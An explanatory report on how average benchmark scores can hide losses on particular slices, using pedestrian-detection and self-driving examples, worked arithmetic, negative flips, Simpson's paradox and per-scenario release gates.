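# How average benchmark gains can hide safety losses in particular scenarios, and how per-scenario release gates are designed

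## Averages, slices and release gates

Before a new version of a machine-learning system replaces an old one, developers run both on the same test cases and compare their scores. The score is usually an average over all the cases, so it can improve while performance in one kind of situation gets worse. For example, a car's new software may detect more pedestrians overall but fewer of those walking on unlit roads. Some developers therefore set separate pass marks for different kinds of situation, in addition to any requirement for the average.

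### One update, from retraining to release

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in a camera image. Suppose a carmaker already has one on the road, and its engineers propose replacing it with a new version trained on a year of extra footage. The version on the road is the baseline, and the new one is the candidate.

To compare the two, the engineers need a test set of images that were not used in training and on which people have marked the pedestrians. KAIST, a public collection of paired colour and thermal images, includes such a set, for example. According to *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018), it holds 2,252 images taken from every 20th frame of the videos, 1,455 showing daytime and 797 showing night. The original boxes marking pedestrians had so many problems that the researchers scored their detector against a corrected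 set.

Scoring starts with matching the detector's boxes to hand-drawn ones. Under the usual rule, which *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) sets out, two boxes match if the area they share is more than half the area they cover together. A hand-drawn box without a match is a missed pedestrian, and a detector's box without one is a false alarm. The miss rate is the number of missed pedestrians divided by the number present. *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) writes it as FN/(TP + FN), where FN (false negatives) is the number of pedestrians missed and TP (true positives) is the number found.

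A miss rate means little on its own, because engineers can always lower it by accepting boxes with a lower confidence score, which produces more false alarms. Researchers therefore measure the miss rate at nine settings, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image, and take the geometric mean. This log-average miss rate is an aggregate score, a single number that averages a system's performance over a whole test set. It also averages over settings, but a car would normally run at only one, so the miss rate that pedestrians face can differ from the published figure.

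A slice is a subset of the test cases that share a stated property. The 797 night images in KAIST are one slice, and the distant pedestrians are another that overlaps with it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* lists subgroup, subpopulation and stratum as synonyms. Someone has to label a slice before anyone can score it, and many datasets have no label for the property that turns out to matter. The Stanford researchers built Domino, a program that searches for weak slices without labels, and tested it on 1,235 models deliberately trained to fail on a known slice. It found 36% of the slices. Teams cannot set a pass mark for a slice that nobody has thought to label, and automatic search does not yet find these slices reliably.

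*WiderPerson* (2019), a benchmark for detecting pedestrians in dense scenes, does not score detectors on riders or partly visible people. Overlooking them does not count as a miss, and detecting them does not count as a false alarm. A detector can therefore overlook everyone half hidden behind a parked van without lowering its score.

The tests so far only score boxes on images. To test how a car brakes or steers, engineers need scenarios, meaning sequences of situations such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car. A scenario group is a slice of such situations that the engineers test and grade together. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, the American driverless taxi operator, does this. Its engineers take conflicts that other road users start, predict how the system would fare, and compare each outcome with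 that of a reference model of driver behaviour. They grade each group as a whole, and the minimum passing score varies by group. Each group's score is still an average, though over fewer scenarios, so a scenario in which the system does better than the reference can offset one in which it does worse. The engineers who draw the groups therefore decide which results can offset each other.

Which scenarios belong in the test depends on the operational design domain, the conditions a driving system is designed for. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. Its wording is almost the same as the definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016.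 The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several neighbouring definitions this March but left this one unchanged. The night slice matters to the release only if the car may drive itself at night, so restricting the domain is one way for a carmaker to deal with a slice on which the candidate fails. The 2022 regulation also names missed detection as a hazard that can arise without any fault in the system, so a detector that works exactly as built can still be unsafe.

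A release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that the candidate must satisfy to be released. Fixing it in advance stops a manager from choosing the pass mark or the slices to suit the results. Google's engineers have built such gates into TensorFlow, the company's machine-learning library. A tutorial from TensorFlow (2021) warns that top-level accuracy "might not be enough" to tell whether a retrained model has improved. With the library's validation tool, a developer can require an absolute floor (a minimum performance, whatever the baseline achieved), a no-regression margin (the largest loss allowed against the baseline), or both. The tool reports failures for each slice and, according to the TensorFlow documentation, passes a candidate only if there are none. Mewald (2018) had already written in *Introducing TensorFlow Model Analysis* that developers need to check a model on all relevant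 slices before deploying it.

The decision to release a whole vehicle relies more on judgment. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a process in which assessors sample scenarios and score the outcomes by set rules. Where safety has to be balanced against cost or other aspects of performance, they also weigh how likely and how severe the failures are. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria, including collision-avoidance testing by scenario group, and says the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.

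### Worse than average, unimproved, or worse than before

Suppose the engineers find that the candidate does badly at night. That could mean any of three things, and people often run them together.

The candidate may do worse at night than on average. This is a slice gap, and an engineer can show one with a single model and a labelled slice. In an extreme case from *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing a necktie, using data they had rigged so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to appear together. Among people without a necktie, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall, but 51.9% of the time if they wore glasses. Because the researchers produced this gap on purpose, it shows how large a gap a good average can hide, but not how common such gaps are. Gaps also arise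 unplanned. The Stanford AI Lab researchers note that models for spotting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they often miss patients who have not yet been treated.

A gap between slices is not evidence that an update did harm. The detector in *Too Far to See?* (2017) had a log-average miss rate of 1.88% on nearby pedestrians in the Caltech benchmark and 41.85% on distant ones. But the best earlier detector in the comparison had a miss rate of 60.51% on distant pedestrians, so replacing it with the new one would have cut the miss rate by almost 19 percentage points on the slice where the new one looks worst. Distant pedestrians fill few pixels, and probably every detector of the time did badly on them.

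A slice can also stay the same while the average improves. For example, a candidate might miss fewer pedestrians by day and just as many by night. The gap between night and average performance widens, so someone who looked only at the gap might report a regression, even though nobody who walks at night is worse off. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a developer owes the people in the slice. To confirm that night performance hasn't changed, engineers have to run both versions on the same night images, using enough of them to tell "no change" from a small loss.

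A slice regression is a slice on which the candidate does worse than the baseline. Finding one also requires testing both versions on the same cases. A slice regression need not coincide with a slice gap, so an engineer who examines only the worst slices can miss it. For example, if the miss rate on nearby pedestrians had doubled from 1.88% in a later version, the near slice would have regressed badly but still been far better than the distant one.

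A slice regression comes from individual cases that changed from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls such a case a negative flip, and a change from wrong to right a positive flip. The researchers found that flips occur even when nothing substantial has changed. Two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, as the researchers assume, replacing one classifier with the other turns 5.2% of all images from right to wrong. A few negative flips are therefore to be expected after any retraining. A slice regresses only when its negative flips outnumber its positive ones by more than chance would explain.

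Published flip rates can't always be compared directly, because researchers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), on language models, divides by the cases that the old version got right, which would turn the 5.2% above into about 6.6%. The choice of test cases matters at least as much as the denominator. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) borrows the idea of a regression set from ordinary software testing. This can be a general test set or a collection of critical uses that a team has put together. Flip rates on critical uses are much more relevant to a safety gate.

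The three findings require different evidence, so the sections below treat them separately and do not count a slice gap as proof of a regression.

### Why developers use averages

An average is useful because it ranks candidates by a single number. *WiderPerson* planned a public leaderboard based on a single miss-rate figure, and it is hard to see how a leaderboard could work otherwise. If one candidate is better by day and another by night, somebody has to judge how much a missed pedestrian at night counts relative to one at noon. With twenty slices, there may be no candidate that wins on all of them.

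An average is also steadier than a slice score because it uses every labelled case. The random error in a score shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. The night slice of KAIST holds about a third of the test images, so its score should be about 1.7 times as noisy as the overall score. A slice with a hundredth of the images would be ten times as noisy. These scores are probably noisier than the image counts suggest, because the 103,128 marked boxes in the full collection show only 1,182 different pedestrians. A team that reacted to every dip in every small slice would spend much of its time responding to random variation.

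The average is the right measure if the test set contains each situation as often as the car will meet it and every miss does equal harm. The candidate with the lower miss rate can then be expected to do less harm in total. Both conditions are hard to meet. Engineers use an exposure weight for how often a situation occurs in use and a severity weight for how much harm a failure in it does. Night images make up 35% of the KAIST test set because 35% of the sampled footage was filmed at night, so the figure is not an estimate of how much a given car will drive after dark.

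Researchers also rely on averages out of habit. They have generally assumed that models keep their ranking in a new setting, so that the best on average in one hospital will be the best in the next. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports MIT work that contradicts this assumption. It found that the best model on average could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the data in the new setting. The MIT team used an algorithm that searches for such reversals, so the range shows that they exist and can be large, but not how often a hospital would encounter one. Heller, Prabhakaran and co-authors (2022) reviewed papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing and found that most evaluation relies on a handful of methods. Outsiders can seldom compute scores for slices themselves, because they need the results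 for each test case, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top venues reported their evaluation results in full.

The advocates of gates therefore don't propose dropping averages. Favarò and colleagues hold that a developer needs both to use aggregate measures and to examine single events.

We first use arithmetic to show how an average can improve while a slice gets worse. We then examine whether this happens in practice, and how often, using experiments on trained models, track tests and crash records of braking for pedestrians at night, and reports on particular releases. Finally, we describe how developers set release gates for each scenario, how much test data the gates need, and how much they delay releases.

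## The arithmetic of a hidden loss

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose engineers divide a test set into slices that do not overlap and together cover every case, such as pedestrians in daylight, on lit roads at night and on unlit roads at night. Write w for a slice's share of all the pedestrians in the set, and m for the miss rate on that slice. With k slices, the average miss rate is

average = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

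Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, write the score of a language-model benchmark the same way, with subject areas as the slices. If the baseline and the candidate take the same test, the shares are the same for both, and so

change in average = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where d is the candidate's miss rate on a slice minus the baseline's. A negative d is an improvement.

The formula works for any score that is a mean over cases, which Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call a decomposable score in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The miss rate at one detector setting is decomposable, but the log-average miss rate that researchers publish is not, because it is a geometric mean over several settings. Take two slices of equal size and two settings. If the detector misses 40% and 10% of pedestrians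 on one slice, and 20% and 20% on the other, the geometric mean is 20% on each. Pooled, the miss rates are 30% and 15%, and their geometric mean is 21.2% rather than 20%. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that, with some metrics, a model can lead on the average of its per-case scores and trail when researchers compute the same metric over the whole data set at once. For a release decision, engineers are better off using the plain miss rate at the setting the car will use.

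The formula can also be used to check published figures, because an average must lie between its lowest and highest slice. Goodall (2024) checked Tesla's crash rates this way in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. For driving without Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, Tesla used to publish one rate with other active safety features running and one without them, but in January 2023 it replaced the two with a single rate. In 8 of the 11 quarters Goodall could compare, the single rate was higher than both old ones, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two. He thinks Tesla probably reclassified some crashes. In the first quarter of 2020, the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 64.1 without them, and the new rate was 61.3. For 61.3 to be their average, about 86% of the miles would have to have been driven without the features,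 roughly six times as many as with them, even though automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe a candidate that does better in daylight and on lit roads at night, and much worse on unlit roads.

| Slice | Share of pedestrians | Baseline miss rate | Candidate miss rate | Share × change (points) |
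|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 4% | 3% | −0.80 |
| Lit night | 17% | 6% | 5% | −0.17 |
| Unlit night | 3% | 12% | 20% | +0.24 |
| All | 100% | 4.58% | 3.85% | −0.73 |

Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the baseline misses 458 and the candidate 385. On unlit roads, where 300 of them are walking, misses rise from 36 to 60, an increase of two thirds. Total misses still fall because the 24 extra misses there are outweighed by 97 fewer elsewhere.

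How much worse could it have done on unlit roads before the average stopped improving? Call the weighted gain on all the other slices G, which here is 0.80 + 0.17 = 0.97 points. The average improves as long as the loss on the unlit slice, multiplied by its share, is smaller than G. The limit is therefore

largest hidden loss = G / share of the slice

or 0.97/0.03, about 32 points. The unlit miss rate could have risen from 12% to 44% with no deterioration in the average.

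Because the share is in the denominator, small slices can have the largest hidden losses. Unlit roads have a 3% share. If the candidate missed every person on them, the miss rate there would rise by 88 points and add 2.64 points to the average. The baseline's misses on all other roads contribute 4.22 points, so the candidate would still have the better average if it cut those misses by 63%.

Someone who knows only the candidate's average miss rate of 3.85% can calculate a ceiling for each slice by dividing that average by the slice's share, because no slice can contribute more than the total. The miss rate is therefore at most 4.8% in daylight and 22.6% on lit roads at night. For unlit roads the result is 128%, which sets no limit because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. An average limits the miss rate only on a slice whose share is larger than the average itself, so very low averages are more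 informative. An average of 0.3%, for example, would mean that the detector misses at most 10% of pedestrians on unlit roads.

All these sums treat the miss rates as known exactly; sampling error, which a later section covers, makes small slices harder still to judge.

### Counting harm instead of misses

The average above treats every miss as equally harmful. A miss on an unlit road may well do more harm, since the driver is less likely to see the person in time and the car may be going faster. Engineers can account for this by multiplying each slice's term by a severity weight.

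If daylight and lit-night misses have a weight of 1 and unlit-night misses a weight of s, the baseline scores 4.22 + 0.36s and the candidate 3.25 + 0.60s. The scores are equal when s = 0.97/0.24, or about 4.04. The candidate is still very slightly better if an unlit-night miss is four times as harmful as any other miss, at 5.65 against 5.66, but worse if it is five times as harmful, at 6.25 against 6.02.

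We can't tell from the test results whether the right weight is four or five. Developers of driving benchmarks simply choose their weights. In *SafeBench* (2022), a platform for evaluating self-driving software, the collision rate counts five times as much as each of the other three safety measures, and measures of driving etiquette get a fifth of the weight of safety measures. Those weights apply to kinds of failure, not kinds of road, but a severity weight for unlit roads would also be a judgment.

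Crash records can inform the choice of weights, but the mix of crashes changes with severity. Waymo found that collisions with vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians, make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of police-reported crashes in general. It warns that performance in low-severity scenarios may therefore not predict high-severity outcomes. A team that estimated its weights from minor crashes would probably set the pedestrian weight too low.

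### A test set with the wrong mix

A loss can also stay hidden because the test set contains too few of the cases where it occurs. In the example, the candidate gains one point on every slice except unlit night, where it loses eight. If a share w of pedestrians are on unlit roads at night, the average worsens by 8w − (1 − w) points, which is zero when w is one ninth. For a car that meets more than about 11% of its pedestrians in those conditions, the candidate is worse even if every miss does equal harm. It would still score better on a test set where only 3% of pedestrians are in those conditions.

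A test set could also lead engineers to reject the candidate even though the update would have reduced total misses. This would happen if 15% of the pedestrians in the test set were on unlit roads, but only 3% of the pedestrians the cars met were.

The mix of scenarios often depends on how the data was collected. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) compared several crash data sets with a reference data set and found that two of them, CISS and GIDAS, were skewed towards severe crashes. A third, SHRP2, had almost the right distribution but no severe crashes, so a system that failed only in severe crashes could do well on it. The researchers combined and reweighted the sources to correct the mix.

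The unit of counting also determines how much each scenario weighs in the average. *VLADriveBench* (2026) checks ten times a second whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches its actions. A ten-second stop at a red light produces 100 checks and two seconds of cruising only 20, so an average over checks would mostly reflect waiting at lights. The benchmark therefore averages over metres of road. For pedestrian detection, the natural unit is a pedestrian. If the engineers weighted slices by images instead, an image of a busy shopping street would count no more than an image of an empty lane.

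Some benchmarks give every group the same weight, as *VehDyn* (2026) does with families of driving manoeuvres. Equal weights would reverse the verdict in the example, because the plain mean of the three miss rates rises from 7.3% to 9.3%. But a team that chose equal weights to be neutral might not realise that they make each pedestrian on an unlit road count about 27 times as much as one in daylight.

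The mix matters more when the system performs less evenly across slices. If the miss rate were the same on every slice, changing the weights would not move the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues saw both cases when they removed surplus questions from overrepresented parts of language-model benchmarks. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, often by a statistically significant amount.

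Engineers who have labelled slices can correct the mix without collecting new images if they know each slice's share of actual use and put those shares into the formula. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Do time of day and day of week matter when comparing Waymo's…* that people crash more often per mile at night, but that researchers had struggled to measure the difference because they lacked data on miles driven at each hour. Waymo (2026) has since filled that gap by combining crash databases with detailed traffic volumes.

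Reweighting also assumes that the cases in a slice resemble those the system encounters in use. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if data were collected selectively, scores for separate groups may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about the selection. Suppose the people who label night images can mark only the pedestrians they can see. Pedestrians in the deepest shadow never enter the test set, so the measured miss rate on unlit roads is too low, and giving the slice more weight does not correct it.

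### A mix that changes between two tests

The comparisons so far have used the same test for both versions. If the tests differ, the average can improve even though the candidate is worse on every slice.

Suppose the engineers tested the baseline in winter on 100 pedestrians, 50 by day and 50 at night. It missed 2 by day (4%) and 10 at night (20%), or 12 in all. They test the candidate in summer on another 100, of whom 80 appear by day and 20 at night. It misses 4 by day (5%) and 5 at night (25%), or 9 in all. The average miss rate fell from 12% to 9% because the summer test had more daytime pedestrians, who are easier to detect.

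This is Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives an example from medicine. In one study, the first treatment succeeded in 81 of 87 patients (93%) and the alternative in 234 of 270 (87%). In another, the first treatment succeeded in 192 of 263 patients (73%) and the alternative in 55 of 80 (69%). The first treatment did better in both studies but worse overall, with 273 successes in 350 patients (78%) against 289 in 350 (83%), because most of its patients were in the study where both treatments did worse.

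The change in an average can be split into a part due to performance and a part due to the mix:

change in average = sum of (new share × change in miss rate) + sum of (change in share × old miss rate)

In the winter and summer tests, the performance part is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, a rise of 1.8 points. The mix part is 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 20, a fall of 4.8 points. Their sum is the 3-point fall that the engineers saw.

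*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls a comparison fair only if both averages use the same mix, and shows that Simpson's paradox is then impossible. On the winter mix, for example, the candidate would have scored 15% against the baseline's 12%. A fixed test set prevents this kind of reversal, but the three-slice example used one and its average still hid the loss on unlit roads. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) likewise distinguishes reversals that come from an imbalance in the mix from those in which subgroups differ in their response. Holding the mix constant corrects only the imbalance, and the paper notes that the two causes can occur together.

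Developers can keep a test set fixed, but they have less control over what happens on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) describes two campus routes of similar length, 1,903 and 1,588 metres. Roads it classes as dynamic, where human drivers tended to intervene more often, made up 22% of one route and 58% of the other. A team that moved its test drives from the 58% route to the 22% route would probably record fewer interventions without changing any software.

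Tesla's figures have the same problem. Its revised reports for the last quarter of 2021 gave 23.0 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 65.8 without. But Goodall notes that drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways until November 2022, so the two rates come from different roads as well as different ways of driving. To address this, *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) adjusts the human crash rate to where and when driverless taxis operate. Earlier comparisons had matched only the county.

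### What net accuracy leaves out

Even with the same test and correct weights, an average records only the net result of many individual changes. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) sorts the cases in an update into four groups: both versions right, both wrong, positive flips and negative flips. Cases on which both versions are right, or both wrong, do not affect the comparison, so

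gain in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Many pairs of flip rates give the same gain. In the three-slice example, the baseline misses 458 of 10,000 pedestrians and the candidate misses 385, which is 73 fewer. The candidate could have found 73 people the baseline missed, while still finding everyone the baseline found. It could also have found all 458 people the baseline missed, but missed 385 the baseline found. The slice results narrow the range slightly. Misses on unlit roads rose from 36 to 60, so there were at least 24 negative flips.

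If the two versions' misses were unrelated, the candidate would miss 3.85% of the 9,542 pedestrians the baseline found, or about 367 people. Yan and colleagues divide the observed flip rate by the rate expected under this assumption, so that they can compare updates with different error rates. Real versions tend to fail on many of the same hard cases, so they produce fewer flips than expected, as the experiments in the next section show.

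A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer negative flips. An exact copy of the baseline has no flips but also no improvement, while a much more accurate model can still fail on cases that the baseline handled correctly. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) names two causes: randomness in training, and differences between the old and new models in design or training data. Engineers who check only the cases on which the detector was unsure can miss some flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in extreme cases, negative flips include cases on which the model was highly confident.

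A slice score is also an average, so it can hide negative flips concentrated in a smaller group within the slice. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 daylight pedestrians in the example are children stepping out from between parked cars. The baseline misses 8 of them and the candidate misses 40. If misses among the other daylight pedestrians fall from 312 to 200, total daylight misses still fall from 320 to 240, and the candidate passes a gate on the daylight slice as a whole. Engineers would notice the loss only if they had labelled those children as a separate slice or compared the two versions case by case.

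### When the average is a sound guide

A lower average reliably means less expected harm only if the exposure and severity weights are right, and errors in the two multiply. At a 3% share, the candidate in the example is worse overall once an unlit-night miss is 4.04 times as harmful as the others. At a 6% share, that threshold falls to 1.96 times. A team that is unsure of the share and the severity, each by a factor of two, may not be able to tell which version is safer overall, even if it has measured every miss rate perfectly.

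Deciding by the average also assumes that it doesn't matter who is harmed. The candidate detects a net 97 more pedestrians in daylight or under street lamps, but misses 24 more on unlit roads. Many people walk in all three conditions and may be safer overall, but someone who walks home from a night shift along an unlit road is not. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds legal, regulatory and ethical considerations to the technical ones in such decisions. A later section of this report discusses whether this shift of risk is acceptable. A developer who thinks it is unacceptable needs a separate limit for unlit roads, because even perfectly chosen exposure and severity weights would let gains for some people offset losses to others.

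## Controlled experiments on trained models

An average score can hide a loss on one slice of the data. To find out how often this happens, researchers train many models and compare each one's overall score with its scores on individual slices. Most of the experiments below use image classifiers, which sort whole pictures into categories, so they provide only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors.

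### Why a better average is usually good news

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on familiar data, meaning new examples from the same source as its training data, and on unfamiliar data, such as photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For most pairs of data sets, the points lay close to a straight line. Accuracy was often much lower on unfamiliar data, but the models ranked in roughly the same order on both.

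The researchers measured the fit with R², which equals 1 when all the points lie exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on new images gathered in the same way. For satellite images, it was 0.984 across 162 models. The satellite result matters most here because the researchers scored each model on unfamiliar images by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. This score on a single slice of the data rose with the score on familiar data.

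R² also gives a rough idea of how often two models swap places, so that the one that does better on familiar data does worse on unfamiliar data. If the points scatter normally,

share of pairs that swap = arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation, here the square root of R². For the satellite images this comes to about 4% of pairs. For the wildlife photographs it is about 11% among models that had first learned from ImageNet (R² of 0.881) and 24% among models trained from scratch (0.536).

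These percentages are for two models drawn at random from a collection that includes weak ones. Successive releases of a product are probably closer in accuracy, and models with similar accuracy swap ranks more often because scatter around the line can easily exceed a small lead. If two versions are equally accurate on familiar data, the line does not predict which will do better on unfamiliar data.

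In a part of the experiment that resembles an ordinary update, Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, using between 1% and 80% of the training data. With more data, the models moved up the line and stayed on it. That should reassure a team that retrains on more footage of the same kind. A team that adds mostly daytime footage also changes the mix, and the effect of that varies. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports experiments that varied each subgroup's share of the training data in three real data sets. Some subgroups scored the same whether the researchers fine-tuned the model only on them or entirely without them. For the most sensitive subgroup, accuracy rose by 0.14 percentage points for each percentage point of share, so cutting its share by ten points would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points.

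A more recent comparison also supports relying on averages. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models of data from wearable devices, splits its results by sex and by age (under 40, and 40 or over). On two of the three types of task, the best model overall was also the best in all four groups. On the third, forecasting, a different model had the best skill score among women. The best model overall led in 11 of 12 comparisons on that score. However, the subgroup tables give only point estimates, and the groups are large and broad compared with pedestrians on unlit roads.

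The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data does not hold for some datasets. Miller and colleagues tested breast cancer detection models on tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They warn that in such cases, researchers who choose models by accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones.

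### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight line often appears because researchers pool different kinds of cases. A model may learn a shortcut, such as recognising an animal by the daylight around it, that helps on most images but hurts on some, and the average then hides the harm. The researchers wrote a program, OODSelect, to look for the images where such shortcuts hurt.

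They first train a large number of models on the same data and record each one's accuracy on familiar test cases. Next they run every model on every unfamiliar case and fill in a table with one row per model and one column per case, entering 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then looks for a set of S columns on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their familiar accuracy. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so it gives each case a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

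correlation + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The second term penalises solutions whose weights do not add up to S, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S, from ten cases to more than 100,000.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set. The most striking result came from 1,800 models that judge whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. These models were trained on four public collections and tested on 71,433 unfamiliar X-rays from a fifth. Across all of those X-rays, familiar and unfamiliar accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 (77%) the correlation was −0.60. The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for the same subset, with a standard error of 0.14, and 0.85 for the full set. By the formula above, in roughly two out of three pairs of models, the one with better familiar accuracy would do worse on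 those 55,000 images. On a smaller subset of 30,000, the correlation was −0.99, so this would happen in about 95% of pairs.

The correlation can be negative on three quarters of the images and strongly positive on the full set because it measures how consistently accuracy falls as models improve, and the fall can be small. If better models lose a little accuracy on the 55,000 images and gain a lot on the other 16,433, their overall accuracy still rises. Engineers deciding on a release would need to know the size of the loss, which the correlation does not give.

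For each data set, the table lists the largest subset with a reported correlation of −0.3 or lower. All the correlations in the table come from the appendix.

| Unfamiliar data | Cases | Selected | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
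| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The effect is weakest in PACS, where models learn to recognise objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons and are then tested on sketches. The program found only 250 sketches that met the threshold, and the correlation was already zero with 750. The last column shows the rank correlation, which uses only the models' order, so a few extreme models cannot drive it. It is positive for PACS and hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is true for the other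 five rows but not for these two.

The first section cited this MIT work through Jarvis, who reported that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support the weaker claim that models with better average performance tend to do worse on the selected cases, though the best model on average is not necessarily the worst on them.

### Does the search create the effect?

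The program picked these cases because they show the effect, and a search through thousands of cases can always find some on which the better models in a particular collection happened to do badly. To rule this out, the researchers split the models at random, using 60% to select the cases, 20% to choose among versions of the search, and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. For the chest X-rays, about 360 models that had no part in the search showed the negative correlation, which would not have happened if it were a chance pattern among the first group of models.

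A random split still leaves similar networks on both sides, such as a 50-layer and a 152-layer version of the same design. The researchers repeated the test with each design family kept entirely on one side. The correlations weakened, but the conclusion for the X-rays held.

They also checked whether random subsets or subsets of difficult images would produce the same effect. Random selections of 55,000 X-rays gave a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set. Selecting the X-rays that most models got wrong gave correlations near zero for small subsets and −0.44 at the lowest. OODSelect reached −0.98 on a subset of the same size, so difficulty or bad labels can explain only part of the effect.

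Holding out models answers the objection only for models, because the researchers did not also hold out X-rays on which to test what the search had found. A hospital that wanted to know how many of next month's patients belong to the affected group would need a description of that group, and the available descriptions lack detail. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices differed significantly between the selected X-rays and the full set. The label "Pleural Other" applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set, a difference too small to define a slice. The researchers also had language models suggest what set the selected images apart, but the results were poor. One suggestion for the sketches in PACS was "extreme weather conditions".

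The subsets also depend on how the models were trained. When the researchers tested vision-language models, which match images to text and had no specific training on these tasks, the correlation on the selected X-rays was 0.94. They caution against interpreting this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included both sets of images or neither.

The study's main limit for release decisions is that it does not show how often a new release is worse than its predecessor on a slice. Salaudeen and colleagues compared models that learned from the same data but differed in design, starting point and settings, and none of these models had replaced another. They also chose well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample of tasks. In the preprint, they write that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of pooling, but in the abstract published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning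 conference, they write "can be", which fits the evidence better.

### Gaps in a single version

Medical researchers had already shown that a good overall score can hide poor performance on a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term "hidden stratification" for unlabelled groups within a category that affect how well a model performs. A radiologist on the team reviewed the errors of an existing chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. He then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

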